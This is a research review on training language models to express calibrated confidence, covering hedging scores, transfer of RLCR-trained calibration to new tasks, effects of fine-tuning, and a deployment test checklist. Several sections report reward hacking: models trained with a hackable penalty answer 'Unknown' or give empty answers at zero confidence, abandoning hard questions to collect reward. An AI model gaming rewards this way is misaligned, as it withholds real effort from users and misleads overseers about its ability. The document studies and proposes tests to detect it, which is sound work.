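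Eikema and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that earlier training should make a model accurate. In their view, training on correctness replaces the model's uncertainty about a particular answer with error rates from a dataset. They accept that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong. From its hedges, a user can learn that the model would probably answer differently if asked again. This information is useful and requires no reference answers. But someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs hedges that reflect how likely it is to be correct.

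### What the faithfulness score can hide

Eikema and colleagues measured the result with a score from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). A judge, in this case GPT-5, reads each answer and estimates, as a probability, how confident its wording sounds. The score for an answer is 1 minus the difference between that probability and the model's self-consistency. They average these scores within ten bands of self-consistency, and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5.

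| Training or prompt | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedges are unrelated to its self-consistency, but blanket hedging scores much higher. A model that conveyed 50 percent confidence in every answer would have an average distance from self-consistency of 0.25 across the ten bands, for a score of 0.75. Adding "possibly" to every answer would therefore score higher than the trained Tülu model and nearly match the two OLMo models. Their hedges varied widely, so they had clearly learned more than blanket hedging. The score doesn't show how much more, but a rank correlation between wording and self-consistency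 would.

The learned hedges would also puzzle many readers. The trained 13-billion-parameter model used "impossible" in 34 percent of its answers and "almost impossible" in another 20 percent, but an answer that turns up in one sample out of ten isn't impossible. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director. The wording reflects how much the model's samples varied, but a person this unsure would say "I don't know" or "my best guess is Bryan Elsley".

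Accuracy for this model fell slightly on new PopQA questions, from 23.6 percent to 21.9 percent with the hedge inside the sentence and to 23.1 percent with it at the end. Nearly all of the answers made only one claim, so the method has not yet been tested on the main difficulty of long answers, where the trainer would have to separate the claims and hedge each one.

### Who judges the hedges

All the projects since BlenderBot use a language model to judge what a hedge conveys or whether a claim is true, so the judge's mistakes affect what the trained model writes. Suppose a fact-checker accepts every true sentence and also 20 percent of the false ones. A sentence with an even chance of being true then passes 60 percent of the time, so the model learns to score it 6 instead of 5. The risk is greater when the fact-checker is a copy of the model, as in the GRPO version of *LoVeC*, because the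 two are likely to make the same mistakes. Search results reduce the problem only where they cover the claim. In the DPO version, replacing GPT-4o's scores with the model's own made the results slightly worse, but they were still better than LUQ's.

A model trained with a simulated reader may learn phrases that influence only that reader. To limit this, Band and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its first-stage version. The human test suggests that this worked, at least for percentages.

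The judge that scored faithfulness had instructions matched to the model's hedges, which users don't have. When Eikema and colleagues retrained a model with a different set of hedges, such as "doubtful" and "good chance", they updated the judge's instructions to match. The model's score was 0.80 instead of 0.78, which they took as a sign that the choice of words matters little. But a model can learn to express confidence in almost any words, as with Lin and colleagues' arbitrary labels "john" and "sam", and a judge that is told what the words mean can interpret them.

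Researchers also rarely compare such hedges with other signs of uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) criticizes evaluations for usually examining hedging, stated confidence and refusal in isolation, often on few models. Band and colleagues suggest fitting the wording to particular groups of readers, which would require data on how each group understands it. A simpler option is to print a number beside the word. A version of Eikema and colleagues' model that predicts a number scored 0.81, so numbers appear to be no harder to learn than words.

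## Whether trained calibration carries over to new tasks

A developer can train confidence only on questions with known answers, but users will ask about other things. Suppose a model has learned to state its confidence on trivia questions. New trivia questions differ least from its training. Other tasks can change the subject (such as a question about drug doses), the answer format (such as a list), or the way the model has to express confidence (such as saying which of two questions it is more likely to get right). Nearly all the results so far come from testing models on new questions from the dataset they were trained on.

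Early work found that training carried over only in part, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. Kadavath and colleagues found that their confidence predictor partly generalised across tasks but struggled with calibration on new ones. Kapoor and colleagues did better on MMLU after training on sixteen datasets, so variety in the training data may help. (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, also report transfer, but of a different skill: producing random outputs that follow a requested distribution.)

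### RLCR outside its training data

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets: TriviaQA, GSM8K, MATH-500, SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested their mathematics-trained models on HotpotQA and the four non-mathematics datasets in that list. The table gives unweighted averages over the new datasets.

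| Method | Trained on HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Trained on mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with a linear probe | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 52.5% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| RLVR with a classifier, cross-entropy loss | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
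| RLVR with a classifier, Brier loss | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after a supervised warm-up | – | – | – | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

A model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well on new tasks (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but its calibration was much worse, with an ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.03. Training with the correctness-only reward left the model worse calibrated on new tasks than it was before any training.

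The separate classifiers transferred poorly. They beat RLCR on mathematics, the trained task, with an AUROC of 0.78, but on new subjects they fell to 0.55 and 0.57, below RLCR's 0.60. A developer who expects questions from many subjects therefore has a reason to prefer RLCR.

RLCR also helped two other models trained on HotpotQA. With OLMo-2-7B, average ECE on the six new datasets fell from 0.48 for the original model to 0.20, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Both models had an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA itself, so their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better on the new tasks than on the training task.

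One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model gave a wrong name, wrote that the person wasn't a well-known figure in oceanography, and stated a confidence of 0.25. The RLVR model gave a different wrong name with full confidence.

The supervised warm-up produced the lowest ECE in the table, but its accuracy was four points below the base model's. Damani and colleagues found in the responses that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. Accuracy rose to 49.8 percent when they added a line to the prompt warning against inserting numbers when a question was unrelated to mathematics, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit the model had learned from training on mathematics.

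The same line in the prompt also raised ECE to 0.21 and lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62, so the warm-up lost part of its calibration advantage. Giving a number instead of a name is probably an easy mistake to recognise, and removing those mistakes left the harder ones.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The next table lists the new datasets separately and adds three other training methods. "Before" is the untrained model, except for CALIBER, where it is a model that had learned only the output format. The studies used different models and prompts, so changes within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows.

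| Training | New task | Accuracy after training | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| | GPQA | 42% | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| | MATH-500 | 45% | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 0.72 |
| | TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| | GSM8K | 86% | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.62 → 0.73 |
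| Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | MedQA (medical exams) | 52% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 72% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Supervised labels from three datasets, GPT-4.1-mini | LegalBench (law) | – | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| | MetaMedQA (medicine) | – | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | – | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| CALIBER on mathematics, 7B | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
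| | GPQA | 38% | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| | TriviaQA | 63% | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| CALIBER on mathematics, 30B | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.89 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.67 |
| | TriviaQA | 57% | 0.30 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.86 |
| | GPQA | 58% | 0.25 → 0.03 | 0.63 → 0.73 |

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 includes both overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA. The model's accuracy was 12 percent on SimpleQA and 91 percent on CommonsenseQA. If the errors within each dataset run in one direction, which is likely at such extreme accuracies, its average confidence was about 46 percent on SimpleQA and 61 percent on CommonsenseQA.

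The RLCR model would have had almost the same average ECE on the six new datasets if it had given its HotpotQA accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It answered 62 percent of ordinary HotpotQA questions correctly, and 44 percent when some of the useful paragraphs were missing, as in training. Using either number throughout would have given an average ECE of 0.24, compared with RLCR's actual 0.21. The better classifier also scored 0.24 and the base model scored 0.40, so a constant confidence would have achieved most of RLCR's improvement over the base model.

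The mathematics-trained model does worse in this comparison. It was right on 69 percent of new Big-Math problems. Assigning 69 percent confidence to every answer on its five new datasets would have given an average ECE of 0.26, against 0.25 for RLCR, and assigning 50 percent would have given 0.20. The model's ECE was 0.54 on SimpleQA, where it was right 12 percent of the time, and 0.34 on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 90 percent of the time. By the same reasoning as before, its average confidence was about 66 percent on SimpleQA and about 56 percent on CommonsenseQA.

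The classifiers' average ECE is also a poor guide to their ECE on individual tasks. The two HotpotQA-trained classifiers were given the same solutions and differed only in their loss. The one trained with cross-entropy loss had an ECE of 0.64 on SimpleQA and 0.07 on GSM8K, while the one trained with Brier loss had 0.06 and 0.63, respectively.

On CommonsenseQA, the base model had an ECE of 0.00 and the RLVR model had an ECE of 0.09. Both were confident about nearly every answer, and high confidence is accurate on an easy dataset, so the base model's low ECE does not show that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's confidence did this better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62 for the base model and 0.50 for RLVR, but its overall level was less accurate than the base model's.

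The same thing happened in the CommonsenseQA test by Bani-Harouni and colleagues. Training seems to have replaced the model's overconfidence with a similar amount of underconfidence. ECE therefore stayed about the same, which could be mistaken for a failure to transfer, while AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Most of the trained model's error must have been underconfidence because, at 72 percent accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.28 to ECE, and only if the model gives every answer full confidence, which would leave AUROC at 0.5. On MedQA, which was harder for the model than its training questions, both measures improved a great deal.

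TruthfulQA is probably another case. Before Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini, it tended to give confidences between 0.85 and 0.95 on their training datasets. If it did so on TruthfulQA too, an ECE of 0.10 means that at least three quarters of its answers were right. On the training datasets it was right between 21 and 50 percent of the time, and it learned to state much lower confidences. Doing the same on easier questions would make it underconfident.

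This training lowered ECE by an average of 0.03 and raised AUROC by an average of 0.05 across the three new domains, compared with 0.57 and 0.17 on new questions from the trained datasets. Part of the gap comes from the starting points, since ECE began between 0.10 and 0.33 on the new domains and above 0.40 on the trained ones. AUROC, which measures discrimination, gives a fairer comparison, and less than a third of its improvement carried over.

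Finlay and colleagues tested their models on three new tasks, all harder for the models than the mathematics they were trained on, so lower confidence always helped. The methods still differed widely. At 7 billion parameters, RLCR had an ECE of 0.15 on GPQA, 0.16 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on SimpleQA. CALIBER, which adds a second confidence before the reasoning, had a lower ECE than RLCR on all three. The same was true at 30 billion parameters, though on SimpleQA a version with one confidence and a mixed target did slightly better than CALIBER, with an ECE of 0.37 against 0.40. The models answered only about 5 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so the AUROC figures for that task depend on relatively few correct answers.

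RLCR also lost accuracy on one of these tasks, GPQA. The 30-billion-parameter model trained with it answered 42.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 59.9 percent for RLVR and 54.0 percent before either kind of training. The cause could again be formatting, because Finlay and colleagues graded GPQA by searching the response for the correct letter. On TriviaQA, where a language model did the grading, RLCR was only 1.2 points behind RLVR.

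### New answer formats and new ways of asking

Bani-Harouni and colleagues took a model trained to state its confidence in a single answer and tested it on QAMPARI questions, where it had to rate each answer in a list. Its ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.53 for the untrained model and 0.11 for one trained on lists. Its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the untrained model and 0.73 for the list-trained one. Single-answer training therefore gave most of the calibration gain that list training did, and about half the gain in discrimination.

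Band and colleagues tested a larger change, from trivia to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, which their model had not been trained to do. They report that it remained significantly better calibrated than models fine-tuned for factual accuracy. As on TriviaQA, some of that advantage may arise because their model hedges and the others hardly do.

Trained calibration carried over less well when the model was asked for its confidence in a different way. Steyvers and colleagues trained some versions of GPT-4.1-mini to rate their confidence in a single answer and others to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on the choice between questions did not improve the ratings. Across the three new domains, ECE was unchanged on average and AUROC fell by 0.02.

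Training on single answers didn't reliably help the model choose between questions either. Its agreement with its own self-consistency ranking fell by 0.02. Its success at picking the question it then answered correctly was unchanged overall, but rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on medicine and from 0.70 to 0.74 on law, and fell from 0.47 to 0.44 on TruthfulQA.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as separate routines, but their design leaves another possibility open. The model rates a single answer after writing it, but chooses between two questions before answering either. The failure to transfer might come from this difference in timing, since Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence before answering and confidence after answering are two different estimates. A test in which the model answers both questions and then picks one would separate these explanations.

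Training on both tasks together worked better, as the results for GPT-4.1-mini's single-answer ratings show.

| New domain | ECE: untrained | Ratings only | Both tasks | AUROC: untrained | Ratings only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

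Training on both tasks improved Llama 3.1 70B's ratings by similar amounts, raising AUROC by 0.03 and lowering ECE by 0.03 compared with training on ratings alone. On the choices, joint training raised GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with its self-consistency ranking from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowered Llama's from 0.69 to 0.66. With only two models, we can't tell whether this difference comes from their size, their earlier training or chance.

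The range of subjects in the training data mattered too. When GPT-4.1-mini learned the choice task on only one of the three training datasets, it improved little or not at all on the other two. The version trained on trivia even got worse at choosing between mathematics problems.

### What the training teaches

A model could be well calibrated on a new task because it has learned a general sense of which of its answers are right. It could also have just learned to state lower confidence, which helps any overconfident model on a hard task. Or the new task could be about as difficult as the old one, so that the model's usual confidence happens to match its accuracy.

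Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning. The model learned little more than its average accuracy, so its results show how calibration transfers in that case. Its accuracy and ECE on each dataset are enough to calculate its average confidence there, if it is overconfident at every confidence level or underconfident at every level.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
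|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 82.8% | 0.023 | 80% | 0.51 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 80% | 0.50 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 80% | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 80% | 0.49 |

The model seems to have stated about 80 percent on everything, including a dataset where it was nearly always wrong.

The other methods taught more than a uniform shift to lower numbers, which can't raise AUROC. AUROC rose in sixteen of the seventeen tests in the earlier table and was practically unchanged in the other. Some of that rise may not reflect new self-knowledge, because untrained models give only a few high confidence values and many of their answers tie. Training that makes a model use more of the scale could expose a ranking it already had, which would still be useful to a reader.

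The level of confidence adapts less well than the ranking. ECE improved on almost every hard task but stayed the same or got worse on most easy ones. This is consistent with confidence staying close to the level that suited the training data. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had its best result on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 62 percent on HotpotQA.

Coincidence can't explain all the good results, however. The 30-billion-parameter CALIBER model was right 82 percent of the time on mathematics and 58 percent on GPQA, and its ECE on GPQA was 0.025. If it had given 82 percent confidence for every answer on the three new tasks, its average ECE would have been 0.42, but it was 0.18. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 0.16, compared with 0.43 if it had always given its own mathematics accuracy as its confidence. Both models had therefore lowered their confidence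 on harder subjects, though not far enough on SimpleQA.

To separate the explanations, a researcher needs to measure AUROC within each new task and compare average confidence with accuracy across tasks of very different difficulty. At least one task should be easier than the training data, because RLCR's underconfidence appeared only on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than the classifiers: the model reasons in writing about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and it uses the same internal representations for answers and confidence.

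There is some evidence that the written reasoning helps calibration carry over. Telling the RLCR model to skip its analysis raised its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23 on HotpotQA, but from 0.21 to 0.26 on the new tasks, where its confidence was then on average no better than a constant 50 percent. Writing an analysis wasn't enough by itself, since prompting the RLVR model to write one only lowered its ECE on new tasks from 0.46 to 0.39.

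The evidence on shared representations is less favourable. A linear probe uses the answering model's own features, but after training on HotpotQA it transferred worse than a separate classifier, with an AUROC of 0.53. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also found that a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.54 on CommonsenseQA and 0.55 on MedQA. If shared representations help, it is probably because training can change them, whereas training a probe on a frozen model leaves them unchanged.

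No study has isolated the effect of training confidence while accuracy changes. Damani and colleagues trained only the confidence of a finished RLVR model, so its accuracy hardly changed, and its AUROC on the new tasks was 0.57. But that model also ranked its HotpotQA answers poorly, so it had little skill to transfer. Steyvers and colleagues used fixed labels and still improved discrimination on new domains, so such improvement doesn't require a changing target.

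The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less. RLCR with a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty had almost the same results on the new tasks, with an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.67, though its accuracy was 2.6 points lower. A model rewarded for declining to answer, then told at test time to answer every question and state its confidence, did much worse, with an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59.

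Results on the trained task understate how much the choice of target for each number matters. When Finlay and colleagues swapped CALIBER's two targets, the smaller model's calibration on mathematics did not worsen, but its ECE rose from 0.30 to 0.53 on SimpleQA and also rose on GPQA and TriviaQA.

### After further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular job after its calibration training, which could unintentionally undo that training. Fine-tuning changes which questions the model gets right, so answers it gives with 70 percent confidence may no longer be correct 70 percent of the time. It also changes the weights that produce the stated confidence.

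*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined how ordinary supervised fine-tuning affects confidence scores computed from token probabilities or repeated samples. It covered six models, from BART Base to Qwen 2.5-14B, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and grade-school mathematics, with twelve scores for each pairing of model and task, or 216 configurations in total. It did not test stated confidence, and none of the models had been trained to be calibrated.

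The measure was the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). An analyst discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records the average quality of the rest. With *A* as the area under the resulting curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 1 means that discarding the least confident answers first works as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 means that it works no better than discarding answers at random. The paper calls this calibration, but the score depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it is closer to a measure of discrimination.

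Fine-tuning lowered the PRR in 112 configurations and raised it in 104. Forty-three of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant. The paper concludes that calibration changes substantially and in an unpredictable direction.

The even split may be partly due to a sign error. Two of the twelve scores are average token probability, which is high when a model is confident, and average token entropy, which is high when confidence is low. Once the sign of the entropy is reversed, the two should rank answers almost identically, so fine-tuning should help or harm both together. But the published changes for the two scores are nearly equal in size and opposite in direction for all eighteen combinations of model and task. For BART on reading comprehension, they are +0.626 and −0.638. The analysis seems not to have reversed the sign, in which case many of the apparent declines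 are improvements. Judged by average token probability alone, fine-tuning improved the ranking in thirteen of the eighteen combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning also exaggerates the change, because some of the original models weren't yet attempting the task. The paper therefore repeated the comparison between the first and last rounds of training. The PRR fell in 110 of the 216 configurations, but only two of those declines were statistically significant.

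Fine-tuning can still replace a correct answer with a wrong one that has a higher confidence score. Before fine-tuning, one model answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that scores also depended on how closely an output resembled the training data, regardless of the output's quality. Fine-tuning tended to make the probability-based scores overconfident and the sampling-based ones underconfident.

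It is uncertain how much of this applies to a model that has learned to write its confidence. Such a model could stop stating its confidence if the new training text contains no confidence statements, or it could keep stating confidence levels that no longer match its accuracy. The RLVR results suggest that training on correctness alone is a particular risk. It raised the base model's average ECE on new tasks from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics, but that base model had never learned calibrated confidence. A direct test would train an RLCR model further for correctness without asking for a confidence, then measure ECE and AUROC again on HotpotQA and the new tasks.

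## Testing a trained model's confidence before using it

Before deploying a model trained to report its confidence, a developer needs to check that the confidence scores are accurate and that training hasn't made the answers worse. ECE alone can't establish either. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, yet its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect zero. The table lists seven tests in the order they should be run, because a failure in an early test makes later results hard to interpret.

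| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| 1. Grade a sample of answers by hand | The model has learned the automatic grader's mistakes |
| 2. Compare accuracy at each level of difficulty with a model trained only for correctness | The model gives up on hard questions |
| 3. Count empty answers with near-zero confidence | The model collects calibration reward without trying |
| 4. Plot the confidence values the model states | The model gives nearly the same number every time |
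| 5. Measure AUROC and the Brier score | The numbers vary but don't separate right answers from wrong ones |
| 6. Repeat the analysis, the answer and the training | The numbers depend on chance or contradict each other |
| 7. Repeat the tests on tasks outside the training data | Confidence stays at the level that suited the training data |

### Grading errors become confidence errors

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, but the grader requires an exact text match and rejects 10 percent of the right answers, such as "JFK" for "John F. Kennedy". The grader accepts 72 percent of the model's answers. The Brier penalty is lowest when confidence equals the share of answers accepted, so the model learns to state 0.72. A test with the same grader would miss this error because it would measure 72 percent accuracy and an ECE of zero. Grading by hand would show that the model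 is underconfident by 8 points.

More generally, if the grader rejects a share *a* of right answers and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones, a model with a true chance *p* of being correct learns to state

$$c = p(1 - a) + (1 - p)\,b$$

This grader would also lower measured discrimination. Model B in the first section's worked example has an AUROC of 0.81, but the measured value would be 0.77 because the grader would mark some of B's confident, correct answers wrong.

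*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) reports that when exact-match grading makes an error on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages, it has almost always rejected a right answer. The paper also measures how much the rejection rate differs between languages. Uneven rates are harder to correct for than a uniform one. If a grader rejects 5 percent of right answers in one language and 25 percent in another, a model that is right 80 percent of the time in both will learn to state a confidence of 0.76 in the first and 0.60 in the second.

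If a grader's only errors are rejections of right answers, a developer needs to read only the rejected answers. In the first example, the grader rejects 28 of every 100 answers, and 8 of those 28 are right, so a sample of 100 rejected answers should contain about 29 right ones. Language models used as graders can also accept wrong answers, so a developer using one should check some accepted answers too.

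Trainers can avoid some of these errors by choosing questions that are easy to grade, as Damani and colleagues did for mathematics. They had found that grading noise can make training unstable. Another option is to correct the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes using estimates of the grader's two error rates to make the reward right on average. For a grade *y* of 1 or 0, the standard correction of this kind is

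$$\tilde{y} = \frac{y - b}{1 - a - b}$$

In the example, an accepted answer would count as 1.11 and a rejected one as 0, and the average over all answers would be 0.80. The paper covers rewards for correctness, but the same correction works for RLCR if the trainer first expands the reward to 2*cy* − *c*² and then replaces *y* with the corrected grade. Putting the corrected grade into the original formula would square it, and a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would then receive a higher reward than an honest attempt with less than an 11 percent chance of being right.

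### Whether the model still tries on hard questions

Confidence reward hacking lowers accuracy on the questions it affects, but average accuracy can still rise. Suppose training raises accuracy from 50 to 80 percent on easy questions and lowers it from 20 to 5 percent on an equal number of hard ones. The average rises from 35 to 42.5 percent, so training looks successful. Tan and colleagues warn that hacking confined to some questions can go unnoticed. To see what was lost, the developer needs to compare the model with a control, the same model trained on the same data for correctness only.

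Tan and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions. They set difficulty by how many of the two useful paragraphs were missing. The table gives accuracy for three of their rewards.

| Reward | None missing | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

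Doubling the penalty makes the reward hackable. An honest answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns zero. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easiest questions and by more than half on the hardest.

With the same reward, accuracy on Big-Math stayed within half a point of the control at every level of difficulty. On DeepMath-103K, a harder mathematics set, accuracy fell almost to zero. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another, so a developer has to run this test on the data used for training.

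The difficulty labels should not come from the trained model's accuracy, because questions it stopped trying to solve would then count as hard. Tan and colleagues labeled each Big-Math problem with the share of attempts in which a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, had solved it.

The next test is to check the answers themselves. By the end of training with a hackable reward, Qwen2.5-3B sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A text search can find these responses, but not gibberish or a made-up name. For two other models they trained, Tan and colleagues had a separate language model judge whether each response declined to answer.

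"Unknown" may be the best response when both useful paragraphs are missing, so it isn't always a sign of hacking. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should then report with full confidence that it lacks the information, or guess with a confidence near zero. The developer has to settle this before counting cases of hacking. The clearest sign of hacking is a high rate of empty answers to questions that the control answers correctly.

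Tests should count malformed responses separately. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both gave models a second chance when software couldn't read their answer or confidence. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but a deployed system may not offer a second chance. Damani et al.'s trained models rarely needed one, but Tan et al. attribute an odd calibration result for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K to the model's many malformed responses.

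### Whether the numbers vary and carry information

A histogram of stated confidence quickly shows whether a model uses the full confidence scale. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model used the full range, with many values between 40 and 80 percent, while the model trained only for correctness put almost everything between 90 and 100 percent. On the datasets outside its training, the correctness-only model was right only about 30 percent of the time when it stated 80 to 90 percent confidence.

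Tan and colleagues also report accuracy minus average confidence, which they call calibration bias. Unlike ECE, it shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half its answers and 0.3 to the rest, and 60 percent of each half are right, its calibration bias is zero but its ECE is 0.3.

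A wide spread of confidence scores can still be noise, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with random noise in the labels. AUROC should therefore be clearly above the chance level of 0.5. The Brier score should be below *A*(1 − *A*), the score the model would get if it gave its overall accuracy *A* as its confidence in every answer.

Both comparisons need enough right answers and enough wrong ones. For the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model, the 95 percent interval for AUROC was ±0.04 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions but ±0.06 on 1,220 CommonsenseQA questions, because the model got only about 100 of the latter wrong. At these sample sizes, a difference of 0.03 between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

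### Repeated analyses and contradictory answers

An RLCR model writes its answer before its analysis and confidence, so a developer can keep the answer fixed and sample the rest again. When Damani and colleagues did this, the standard deviation of the stated confidence was low for most answers. When they instead sampled 16 complete responses to each question, with new reasoning and sometimes new answers, the confidence varied noticeably more.

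This pattern is right because confidence should depend more on the solution than on the wording of the analysis. Low variation alone is weak evidence, since a model that always outputs 80 percent confidence has a standard deviation of zero in both tests.

Their other consistency test is for questions with only one right answer. The developer samples several responses, averages the confidence stated for each distinct answer, and adds up the averages. The sum should be at most 1. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened:

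| Answer | Responses | Stated confidence | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 1932 | 3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.9 |

The averages add up to 1.25, which is too high by at least 0.25. The developer can see this without knowing the date, so the test also works on questions that have no reference answer. A sum below 1 can be reasonable, because the right answer may not be among those sampled.

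On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered closely around 1. On datasets it wasn't trained on, they tended to exceed 1 but were much closer to 1 than the correctness-only model's sums.

A perfectly calibrated model can still fail this test by giving conflicting answers confidences that add up to more than 1. For example, in ten attempts at each question, a model might give the right answer nine times and a wrong one once, always with 90 percent confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidences in the two answers add up to 1.8. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times with full confidence passes, because its sum is exactly 1. The test therefore can't replace grading the answers.

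Training results may also vary by chance, which could explain the two-point swings in accuracy in Ma and colleagues' DCPO experiments. A developer choosing between two rewards based on a difference that small should train a model with each reward more than once.

The last test uses tasks outside the training data. At least one of them is easier than the training questions, because harder tasks alone would not have revealed RLCR's underconfidence on CommonsenseQA.

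### Whether the confidence improves decisions

The ten answers about the bridge also show how stated confidence can help choose an answer. A majority vote picks 1930, which has four votes. Weighting each vote by its confidence picks 1932, the right answer, with a total of 1.8 against 1.4. Taking the single most confident response picks 1934, which one response gave with a confidence of 0.7.

Damani and colleagues compared these methods using the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model, averaging accuracy over HotpotQA and six other datasets. Accuracy rose with the number of samples. Confidence-weighted voting did better than plain majority voting, choosing the most confident response, and two methods based on the probability of the generated text. All the votes came from the RLCR model, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence-weighted voting with that model would beat plain majority voting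 with a model trained only for correctness. A developer choosing between the two models would need that comparison, with the same amount of computation for each.

If weighting votes by confidence gives better results than plain majority voting, this suggests that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, since stating the same confidence every time would give the same result as the plain vote. AUROC doesn't isolate this ability, because a model can get a good AUROC just by recognising which questions are hard. Halving every confidence number would leave the winner unchanged, so weighted voting doesn't test the overall level of confidence.

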